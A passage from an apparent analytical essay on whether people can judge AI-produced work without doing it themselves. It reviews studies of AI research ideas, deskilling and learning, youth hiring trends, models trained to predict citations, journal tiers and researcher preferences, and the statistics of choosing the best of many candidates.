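| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Judged on paper, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. Their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, also on every measure. The human ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 ideas, that lead could be due to chance. It is significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project are not really independent.

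The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but might not produce a paper at all otherwise. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method hardly beat a simple alternative or used too much computing power. They also noticed weaknesses that had already been visible in the written ideas, such as a missing comparison with earlier work. For six AI ideas, the researchers used a cheaper automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters. This may have hurt the scores, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

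Average scores understate how hard the early judgements were. Human ideas kept their average score on three of the four measures, but for both human and AI ideas, scores on paper were mostly only weakly related to later scores. For AI ideas, the relation was moderately negative on excitement. In this small sample, a reviewer who picked the AI ideas that seemed most exciting on paper would probably have done worse than one who picked at random.

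This strongly supports the claim that somebody has to do the work before anyone can judge an idea well, but it supports much more weakly the claim that the judge has to do it. The reviewers who overrated the AI ideas were experienced researchers, so their own practice didn't prevent the mistake. The later reviewers had more evidence because someone else had spent a hundred hours on each project, and each review took them less than an hour. Their scores are still only opinions, though better informed. Today's models may write ideas that hold up better when tested than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI agents can also run many such experiments themselves, which would give evaluators results to read instead of proposals.

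### What people learn when AI does part of the task

Experiments on learning test something closer to Osmani's claim about juniors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

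The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and they weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, and finding errors is much of what a code reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the result seems to apply to anyone learning something new.

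Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their bugs averaged 24% and were also the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered later.

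*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which sorts these studies by design, describes other experiments in which AI help either harmed or improved people's later unaided performance. In trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved performance at first but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once the help was gone. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Participants who had the assistant explain concepts did best. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they lost the assistant.

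*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm after AI was taken away, and modest benefits for less educated participants. However, its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so the study didn't test whether anyone could do a new one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. People who struggle with puzzles are more likely to ask for help, which could explain some of the difference.

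Most of the evidence about *how* people use AI has this weakness, because participants chose how to use it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, got around it by trying to change those choices. In their study, 704 people practised arithmetic with fractions, and those with an AI assistant could ask it for a hint or the whole answer. A random subset of those with the assistant saw regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for complete answers and raised their odds of success on the unaided test by about half. Awarding more points for answers reached with less help had no detectable effect. The feedback may also have made people try harder in general, but the experiment is still better evidence than comparisons of self-chosen groups that handing over the whole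 task is what harms learning.

People may not notice when they have learned less. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a board game with AI help and then without it. Alone, they did not reliably do better than people who had never had help, yet they rated their own success higher. Participants who had done better with AI also tended to do worse alone.

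Longer-term data suggest the effect depends on who is learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but there was no such link among users who had qualified for elite contests. The 13 junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) mostly said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Some guarded against this with a rule, such as never using a function they didn't understand.

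These experiments show that people often learn less when AI does the part of a task they were supposed to learn. It is reasonable to infer that they would also become worse evaluators, and Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions are the most direct evidence for this. However, none of the experiments trained people to judge AI output, and most lasted an hour or two.

### Whether experts lose the judgement they have

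The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and software can now highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

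A drop that large in three months would be alarming if it were a loss of skill, but the study can't establish that. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and it did not report how long they spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes these results as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

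Critics also point out that the patients differed before and after. But one of those differences should by itself have raised the detection rate, because the share of women fell from 62% to 55% and doctors found adenomas more often in men. A different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, led to an editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. The evidence from medicine justifies further investigation but not much more.

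Even if the drop was a loss of skill, it doesn't quite fit the claim that judges must do the work, because the doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies. The software took over part of the looking, which is itself a kind of judging. The closest parallel is an evaluator who lets an AI judge point out the errors in each draft and later has to find errors without it.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that has an automated checker that sometimes fails and must decide how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. Skilled staff add less while a better checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In an illustrative example, a better checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%, but the organisation that has it keeps no routine practice. When the checker first fails, its staff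 catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the organisation with the worse checker. The organisation foresees this loss of skill and accepts it because practice costs more than it seems to be worth, not because anyone is careless or overconfident.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying was a better predictor of manual landing skill than total flying experience. That study is observational too, but regulators already require recent practice. To fly a type of aircraft, an American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in that type within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and practise specified emergencies every year, on a simulator if necessary.

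If simulator exercises can maintain a skill, people can keep their judgement without producing everything they evaluate. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They are less sure that exercises can reproduce the variety of cases people meet in ordinary work.

### Where the next experts will come from

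If juniors learn judgement on the job, it matters whether firms hire them. Catalini and colleagues' Missing Junior Loop assumes that AI will take over the work that used to train them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds some signs of this in American payroll data. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and very little from layoffs.

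In the same data, employment is rising among experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. That is consistent with Osmani's view that firms still want judgement but are offering fewer people the chance to develop it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI became widespread.

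French figures look similar. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC, which found that permanent hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. For young software developers and engineers, it had fallen 42%. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), firms that use AI intensively had not significantly reduced their total staff compared with other firms. The researchers couldn't establish the cause, partly because they measured firms' use of AI only in early 2026, long after the gap had appeared.

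Other studies find little or no effect of AI on young people's employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. In Canada, HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that monthly youth hiring rates fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people.

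Economists mainly want to know whether AI caused the drop in hiring of young developers, but the cause matters less for the supply of future evaluators. If firms hire 42% fewer young developers, fewer people will spend their twenties fixing bugs, even if the reason is higher interest rates. The cause does affect how long the shortage will last, because hiring could recover with the economy but probably wouldn't if agents had taken over the work. Employment figures also don't capture the whole problem, since a junior who gets a job may spend it approving an agent's code.

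### Critics, editors and coaches

Film critics rarely make films, and few editors could write the novels they improve. A sixty-year-old gymnastics coach can see what went wrong in a vault she is too old to perform. If these people judge well, good judgement can't depend on still doing the work or on being able to do it at the same level.

Lemmer-Webber accepts that the record producer Rick Rubin and Steve Jobs of Apple both had strong taste without practising the craft themselves. But Lemmer-Webber argues that they were choosing among the work of people with exceptional taste, whereas someone who directs a language model is choosing among averages. This is a good reason to expect worse results from directing a model. However, by accepting the two examples, Lemmer-Webber concedes the main point, that someone who doesn't do the work can judge it well.

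However, the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Many coaches used to compete, so their judgement may come from what they learned by competing. People also remember the rare outsider with superb taste and forget the many whose taste was ordinary. And when coaches suggest a change, they can watch the next attempt and see at once whether it worked. This is the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein call for, and the hospital editor gets nothing like it.

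The experiments on learning can't settle the matter, because they compare people who did a task with AI to people who did it without. A better test would randomly split newcomers to a field into three groups that train for the same number of hours. One group would do the work without AI. A second would only review AI output but would soon learn how each piece turned out, and a third would review without learning the outcomes. All three would then look for errors in new work without help, once right after training and again some months later. If judgement depends on doing the work, the first group should clearly beat the second. If it depends on feedback, the first two should do about equally well and the third should do worse.

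Experts would need a separate trial, in which some stop producing work and only review it while others continue to do both. Gan and Gan propose a similar study that would follow staff over time and link records of the work they do to repeated tests of what they can detect unaided. Participants may not stick to their assigned group. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, despite explicit warnings.

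## The view that models will learn to judge as well

Models might learn good judgement from the same kinds of feedback that people need. If Shumer is right that an AI can learn taste by training on it, human taste is worth paying for only until models catch up. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on *research taste*, the ability to judge which research ideas are worth pursuing. Models' results range from near chance to better than a panel of journal editors, depending largely on what the model has to predict and whether it has trained on similar examples.

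### Why taste might be a temporary edge

In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer argues from his own work. He describes the app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished one. While he is away, the model writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and changes whatever doesn't look or feel right. The blog post *AI and taste* (2026) quotes a longer version of the essay, in which Shumer credits OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with "something that felt, for the first time, like judgment". Shumer runs a company that builds AI products, and he doesn't compare the results with what a good designer would have made. But his example shows a model rejecting some of its own drafts before a person sees them.

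*Taste Is Not a Moat* explains how people would lose their advantage in taste. It compares taste to "alpha", the finance term for returns above the market's, which shrink as other investors copy the strategy. As with Catalini and colleagues' Codifier's Curse, people who use their taste help to train the models that compete with them. This happens even if nobody records their corrections, because the drafts they approve attract clicks and imitators, which influence what later models learn. TikTok already does something similar by combining millions of people's swipes and replays, each of which means little alone.

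The hospital editor's choices also provide a signal. Choosing one leaflet out of twenty records 19 comparisons, each between the chosen leaflet and a rejected one. An editor who did this fifty times a year would produce 950 comparisons without extra work.

In *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, Su (2026) compares talk of taste to earlier predictions that "prompt engineering", the skill of wording requests to a model, would become a lasting profession. Models soon stopped needing such careful prompts, and Su expects talk of taste to fade too. He suspects that many people use the word for whatever AI can't do yet, as people once pointed to chess, then Go, then art. Others use it to mean knowing which products the public will love, an ability Su thinks almost nobody has. He accepts that someone with the taste of Steve Jobs will become more valuable, but says that none of the product managers he has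 worked with who believed they had such taste were right.

Su's point that taste is rare seems the stronger of the two, because most firms will compare a model with the evaluators they can hire. However, he offers no measurements of either. The argument also depends on the training signal measuring the right thing. A model trained on the hospital editor's choices would learn what the editor likes, which may not be what patients understand.

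### Predicting citations and journals

Citations are an unusually full record of what scientists think of one another's work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, Scientific Judge, trained on them. The training data was about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair clearly more cited than the other. The model reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. The training rewards it for picking the more cited paper.

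The best version was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, and on 83.1% of pairs of papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Tong and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The same model scored 69.7% before this training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%, so the training mainly raised a small model to about the level of a leading one. Tong and colleagues report no human score on these pairs, so the study can't show whether the model does better than an experienced researcher.

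Scientific Judge seems to have learned something more general than citation habits, because it also predicted which of two submissions to a machine learning conference had higher review scores. Its accuracy was 88.5%, up from 76.8% before training. But an abstract usually reports what the researchers found, which makes it easier to judge than an untested idea. Si and colleagues' experiment showed how much opinions of an idea can change once someone carries it out.

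Citations are harder to predict when the papers are similar and the results are hidden. In an earlier test, general models from late 2025 compared 38 papers, all on using reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. The models saw a description of each paper's method but not its results, and did badly at predicting how fast the papers would gather citations. These models were also older than the ones Tong and colleagues tested.

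Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, also hid the results by reducing recent articles to short pitches that gave the research question and the theory but no methods or findings. Evaluators then judged which of four journal tiers had published each article. The main test used 120 pitches from management research, 30 from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

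Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members each rated eight pitches and were right 36.2% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where it wasn't tied. Eleven leading general models averaged 31.1%. A small open model reached 59.2% after fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. Its examples were about 4,500 earlier pitches, each labelled with its journal's tier. In the other seven social sciences, the best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology, but no people took those tests.

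The 59.2% is impressive for a model with only four billion parameters, but the comparison makes it look better than it should. Each pitch averaged about three expert ratings, so a majority often meant two people out of three. The journals had also judged complete papers rather than pitches, so an editor who liked an idea was marked wrong if it ended up in a minor journal because the data were weak.

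The tuned models' confidence helped predict whether they were right, while the editors' confidence showed no significant relation to their accuracy. The models' most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time, averaged across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using the models for triage, so that a journal could act quickly on the cases where a model is most confident and leave the rest to reviewers.

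### Predicting what researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, uses opinions collected for the purpose rather than existing records such as citations and journal decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in response to 45 prompts, each describing a problem. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them scored the proposals for each prompt, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

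The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored at least two points apart. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these verdicts with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The verdicts and scores agreed 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

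The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Every other model, including models released after Fable 5 such as Claude Opus 5, scored within the range that guessing could easily produce. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Fable 5 is probably worse than the researchers at this task, but the size of the gap is unclear.

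Much of the gap may come from how models judged pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. They tended to favour the proposal that answered it more directly, even though they could see the scoring guide, in which researchers were asked not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. To score 60% overall, it must have got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, which is much worse than guessing. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Better training could probably correct this tendency without giving the models any new understanding of research.

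The 77% is also roughly how well researchers do on pairs where at least one of them sees a clear difference, not on all pairs. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels was 49%. It rose to 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after the discussion, and requiring the two-point gap raised it further.

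In an online discussion of the results, critics objected that the researchers could talk to each other while the models worked alone. A researcher who worked on the benchmark agreed that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but pointed out that each label came from only two people working for under an hour each. The study's schedule gave each researcher about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. Another critic doubted that either the people or the models had enough time and information to form a considered opinion. Nobody has run the proposed experiments, so Fable 5 may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the researchers.

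More time would settle some of the researchers' disagreements. In 17% of the ones they discussed, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But in 23% they had different expectations of how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. Experiments could eventually resolve the differences in expectation, but two well-informed researchers could still disagree about how much novelty matters.

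For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed far more people. They took the central question of each of a set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 language models propose hypotheses, and sent five of these to each preprint's authors. In all, 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt them.

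Three general models then rated the same hypotheses under the same instructions. Their scores correlated with the scientists' at less than 0.35 on every measure, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was partly because the models gave almost everything a score slightly above the middle. All three date from 2025, so newer models may do better. Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses, it correctly predicted which one a scientist had rated higher 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the measure.

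For comparison with human judges, Bao and colleagues found that conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two submissions was better. Those reviewers judged whole papers by other people, while the tuned model predicted how authors would rate short ideas about their own work. The comparison suggests that 62% to 69% is respectable, but it doesn't show that the model judges ideas better than a scientist would.

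| Study | What the judge predicts | People | General models | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers has more citations | Not measured | 81.6% (best) | 82.7% |
| Gong and colleagues | Which of four journal tiers published an idea | 41.6% (majority vote) | 31.1% (average) | 59.2% |
| Baig and colleagues | Which of two proposals a researcher preferred | 77% | 60% (best) | Not tested |
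| Bao and colleagues | Which of two ideas a scientist rated higher | 61% (on a different task) | 41–55% | 62–69% |

### Why the scores differ so much

These studies seem to contradict one another mainly because they use different labels. A competent study on a fashionable topic could get many citations, appear in a middling journal and bore a researcher who reads it. A model would be right to predict high citations for that study but wrong to predict a top journal.

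Some labels are also much noisier than others. A citation count adds up the decisions of many people, while a label in TASTE is one researcher's opinion after talking to one other. Suppose each researcher independently matches the majority view of a pair of proposals with probability $p$. Two researchers agree when both match the majority or both go against it, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

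If $a$ is 0.53, as it was before discussion and filtering, $p$ is about 0.62, so even a judge who always knew the majority view would match one researcher's labels only about 62% of the time. If $a$ is 0.77, $p$ is about 0.87. Fable 5's 60% is therefore well below the limit for the filtered labels, but a score of 60% on the unfiltered labels would have been close to the limit. These limits are approximate because real pairs vary in difficulty.

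Another reason is that judging which of two ideas is better is different from sorting ideas into tiers. When Gong and colleagues asked general models to place pitches in one of four tiers, the models did little better than chance. But when the researchers showed them two pitches and asked which was better, three leading models were right between 74% and 79% of the time, against 84.3% for a tuned model. The general models could order pitches fairly well but couldn't place the boundaries between tiers, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier.

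The editors had a similar problem. They hardly agreed on the exact tier (kappa 0.05) but agreed moderately on the order (Krippendorff's alpha 0.31). The tuned models had seen thousands of examples of where the boundaries between tiers lay. Some of the models' lead over the editors probably comes from that rather than from a better sense of which ideas are good. Gong and colleagues could have checked this by asking the editors to compare pairs, but they didn't.

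In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with simple accept-or-reject decisions. They reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from submissions to a machine learning conference, leaving out the results, and used the reviewers' scores to label each one sound or weak. Twelve general models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. On average, they accepted 74.0% of the weak proposals (their *false acceptance rate*) and rejected 8.2% of the sound ones (their *false rejection rate*).

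When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the false acceptance rate fell to 19.9%, but the false rejection rate rose to 63.8%. The average of the share of weak proposals rejected and the share of sound ones accepted was 58.9% with the ordinary instructions and 58.2% with the strict ones. By this measure, the strict instructions made the models harsher but no better at telling weak proposals from sound ones.

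The reviewers had seen full papers, so they may have labelled some proposals "weak" because of results that the models never saw. To check, Ho and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers labelled weak. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.4 rejected 64.6% of the weak proposals and accepted 74.6% of the sound ones, but with strict instructions it rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict instructions.

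A model that can only rank leaflets correctly may be enough for someone choosing one from twenty. But a hospital that wants to know whether any of the twenty is safe to print needs a judge with a dependable standard, and general models seem to be weakest at applying one.

### Where the training signal is scarce

Tuning improved accuracy in all three studies that tested it, and Gong and colleagues spent only about $10 per field to tune one of their models. These results support Shumer's claim, at least where thousands of past verdicts are available. They also suggest that human judgement will stay valuable longest where such records are scarce.

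Collecting judgments can take a lot of time when nobody has kept a record of them. Going by its schedule, TASTE required about 90 hours of researchers' time for scoring and discussion and produced 92 usable pairs, or roughly one per hour. Tong and colleagues got hundreds of thousands of pairs from existing citations. Developers could also save the choices that researchers already make between a model's proposals.

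Baig and colleagues tried to teach models by including a few of the researchers' verdicts in the prompt as examples. The examples helped some models and not others, and the best score was 66%. Many of the models' explanations relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A judge trained in one field can be useful in another, but usually less so. When Tong and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics pairs rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. Gong and colleagues' models lost more accuracy in other fields. The one that transferred best scored 55.0% on management research and averaged 37.9% on the other seven fields. A judge of hospital leaflets would presumably need to be trained on records about leaflets, ideally including what patients understood.

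It is also unclear how much reasoning helps. Fable 5's accuracy on TASTE rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, but none of the other models improved in the same way. In Gong and colleagues' test, a model that learned to reason before answering scored 40.3%, well below the models that learned only the labels. People often struggle to explain their taste, and Gong and colleagues think models may also learn it better from examples than from explicit reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tong and colleagues trained their judge to reason and it worked well.

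### Comparing a model's next step with a researcher's

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026, describes a test closer to everyday research. The company looked at sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion.

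In Anthropic's comparison with researchers, suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* misread a score of 50% as meaning that a researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher could have done better, and it warned that the comparison was not like for like.

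At another 127 moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held generally, researchers would have to go wrong at over two thirds of their steps for Mythos Preview to have the better suggestion more than half the time. The judge was also a Claude model, and it may prefer suggestions that resemble its own.

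The trend is better evidence than the level, because every model was tested on the same moments. A rise of 13 percentage points in five months suggests that models are getting better at small research decisions. Deciding what to try next on a known problem is still much narrower than deciding which problem to work on. Anthropic says people are better for now at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, but it also suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

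### Whether past verdicts can teach a judge to recognise something new

A model that learns from past verdicts may undervalue work unlike what those verdicts favored. Bao and colleagues accept that a model can learn a field's current taste, as their results suggest, but they think it is much harder to learn how taste changes, because scientists keep arguing about what should count as novel or plausible. Gong and colleagues also admit that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant theories.

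Journals seldom print findings of no effect, so a judge trained on published papers would have few examples from which to learn when such a finding is important. Bao and colleagues found that every model they tested proposed hypotheses of no effect less often than scientists did.

Standards also shift. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent management pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. The older model put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which the researchers attribute to journals becoming more selective. It also had about a quarter fewer training examples, which may explain part of the gap. It still scored higher than the editors' majority vote, so most of what it learned seems to have remained useful, at least over a few years of ordinary change.

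None of these tests shows whether a model could recognise a breakthrough. If one pair in a hundred contained a paper that later transformed its field, a judge could get every such pair wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. Citation counts can also miss these papers because some attract little notice for years. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Human gatekeepers are conservative too. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. A higher rating for probability of being true increased their willingness to adopt an idea about two and a half times as much as an equally higher rating for novelty. Any preference for safe work that models learn from journals came from people in the first place. Nobody has shown that an AI judge would be more conservative than the editors it replaced.

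Human gatekeepers disagree with one another, which gives unusual work more than one chance. Suppose each editor has a 10% chance of accepting a strange but excellent paper. If its author tries five journals and the editors judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 41%. If all five journals use the same AI judge, the chance stays at 10%. Gong and colleagues' tuned management models agreed with one another far more than the people did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.60 compared with 0.03 to 0.05. Most of the disagreement among people is probably noise that makes them less accurate on average, but it also makes them less likely to all make the same mistake.

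Gong and colleagues recommend retraining their models regularly to keep up with a field. But if journals came to rely on such models, the newer records would mostly be decisions that earlier models had influenced. Experiments could provide training data free of that influence. A laboratory could carry out a few of the proposals that its AI judge had rejected and train the next judge on the results.

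## How much a judge gains from having more candidates

A model can write a hundred leaflets almost as easily as four, so a hospital with a mediocre judge might hope to compensate by generating more drafts. How much this helps depends on how closely the judge's scores follow quality, how much the drafts differ in quality, and how many drafts there are.

### The gain from picking the top-scored candidate

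Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of quality among the candidates for a task. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated to quality and 1 if they match it perfectly. If quality and scores follow a joint normal distribution, a candidate whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality $\rho\sigma z$ above average.

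The judge picks the highest of $n$ scores. On average, that score is $m(n)$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with picking at random, the judge therefore gains

$$\text{gain} = \rho \, \sigma \, m(n)$$

The blog post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for $m(n)$, which a computer can evaluate. The table shows the gain, in units of $\sigma$, for a weak judge and a good one. When choosing between two random candidates, the weak judge would pick the better one about 60% of the time and the good judge about 80%.

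| Candidates | $m(n)$ | Gain if $\rho$ = 0.3 | Gain if $\rho$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.59 |

The good judge gains more from 4 candidates than the weak judge gains from 100. The weak judge would need about 200 to gain as much. Doubling $\rho$ doubles the gain, but going from 4 candidates to 100 multiplies it by less than 2.5.

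This matters when the editor has to choose between reading a few leaflets carefully and skimming many. If a careful reading takes 25 times as long as a skim, the editor can read four leaflets or skim a hundred in the same time. Careful reading gains slightly more if it raises $\rho$ from 0.3 to 0.8. If it raises $\rho$ only to 0.6, the four careful readings gain 0.62σ, which is less than the editor would gain by skimming.

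The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws from the same distribution and that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. A tired editor's $\rho$ may be lower by the ninetieth draft. The formula also assumes that scores follow quality as closely among the best candidates as among ordinary ones. A leaflet that is already correct and clear probably can't be improved much, so the gain from a hundred drafts would be smaller than the table shows. With research ideas, a few candidates may be far better than the rest, and a judge who could recognise them would gain more than the table shows.

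The average quality of the candidates matters too, because the winner's expected quality is that average plus the gain. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from MBA students with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for $50 or less. About 20 young Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4%, or 49.3% when the prompt included good ideas from earlier classes.

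The spread of quality was similar in all the groups, but GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. A moderate lead in the average can become a very large lead among the best candidates, which are the ones a company would develop. Having a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style hardly changed the ratings, so better writing doesn't seem to explain the lead. However, the ratings measured stated intent to buy, which is only a proxy for buying, and the human ideas came from a single course.

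### Why the winner disappoints

A judge who picks the candidate with the highest score should expect it to be worse than its score suggests. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even when the scores are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average). The winner is often a candidate whose score was too high by chance.

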